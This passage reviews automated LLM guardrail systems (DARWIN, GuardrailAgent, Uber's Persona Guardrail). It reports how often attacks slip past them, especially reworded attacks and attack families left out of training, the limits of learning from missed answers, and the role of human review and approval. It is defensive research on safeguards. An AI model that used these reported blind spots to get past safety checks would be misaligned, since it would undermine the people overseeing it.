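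Attacks from families left out of training still got past the guardrail 26% of the time, down from 54% at an earlier stage. DARWIN also takes its definition of harm from the original datasets. It can generate many disguises for a weapon request, but if those datasets don't label gambling advice as harmful, training on more disguises won't teach the guardrail to block it. A customer or staff member would have to notice that gap.

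*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can be updated without human involvement or retraining a classifier. The system stores known attacks, harmful answers and summaries of attack methods, and a language model compares new prompts and answers with these records. It regularly searches for new public datasets and research papers, using a dataset's popularity as a rough guide to its quality. If the check on prompts misses an attack but the check on answers catches it, the system also stores that prompt for future comparisons.

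The system started with no stored attacks, and its detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after it processed about 90 attacks. It learned attacks with fixed templates quickly but did much worse on two methods that reword each attack many times. The full system, with its public sources, still missed 9% to 30% of those attacks, depending on the method and the target model. It also wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4.

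The check on answers limits what the system can learn from its failures. Chang and colleagues tested both checks on attacks that had drawn unsafe answers from one model. The check on prompts missed 13.7% of the attacks, and the check on answers caught only 15.9% of those misses. Out of 1,000 such attacks, about 137 would get past the check on prompts and the check on answers would catch 22 of them, so the system would never learn from the other 115. A person reviewing a random sample of the unflagged answers could find some of these.

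Uber's Persona Guardrail leaves the most work to people, although most updates only require editing the written lists of what each assistant may and may not do. Pal and colleagues started with a general description of each assistant, which caught 57.3% of requests outside the assistant's purpose. Adding a list of permitted requests raised this to 83.3%, and one revision based on the errors raised it to 93.5%, with almost no change in false alarms. A longer policy isn't always better, because adding a list of forbidden requests caught slightly more but raised false alarms from 3.6% to 8.2%.

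At Uber, a program groups the errors and drafts changes to the lists, but it can't alter labels, approve its own draft or change the live policy. Each draft must pass tests on clear-cut cases, attacks and real traffic, with separate requirements for security and usefulness to customers. Unlike Sangfor's single F1 score, these requirements can stop an update that catches more attacks by blocking more customers. A person must also approve every update before it goes live.

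Pal and colleagues report that in production the guardrail wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate messages and lets through fewer than 2% of forbidden ones. They don't say how many reviewed conversations these rates are based on. To be 95% confident that an assistant's guardrail misses fewer than 2% of forbidden messages, reviewers would need to check about 150 confirmed forbidden messages and find no misses.
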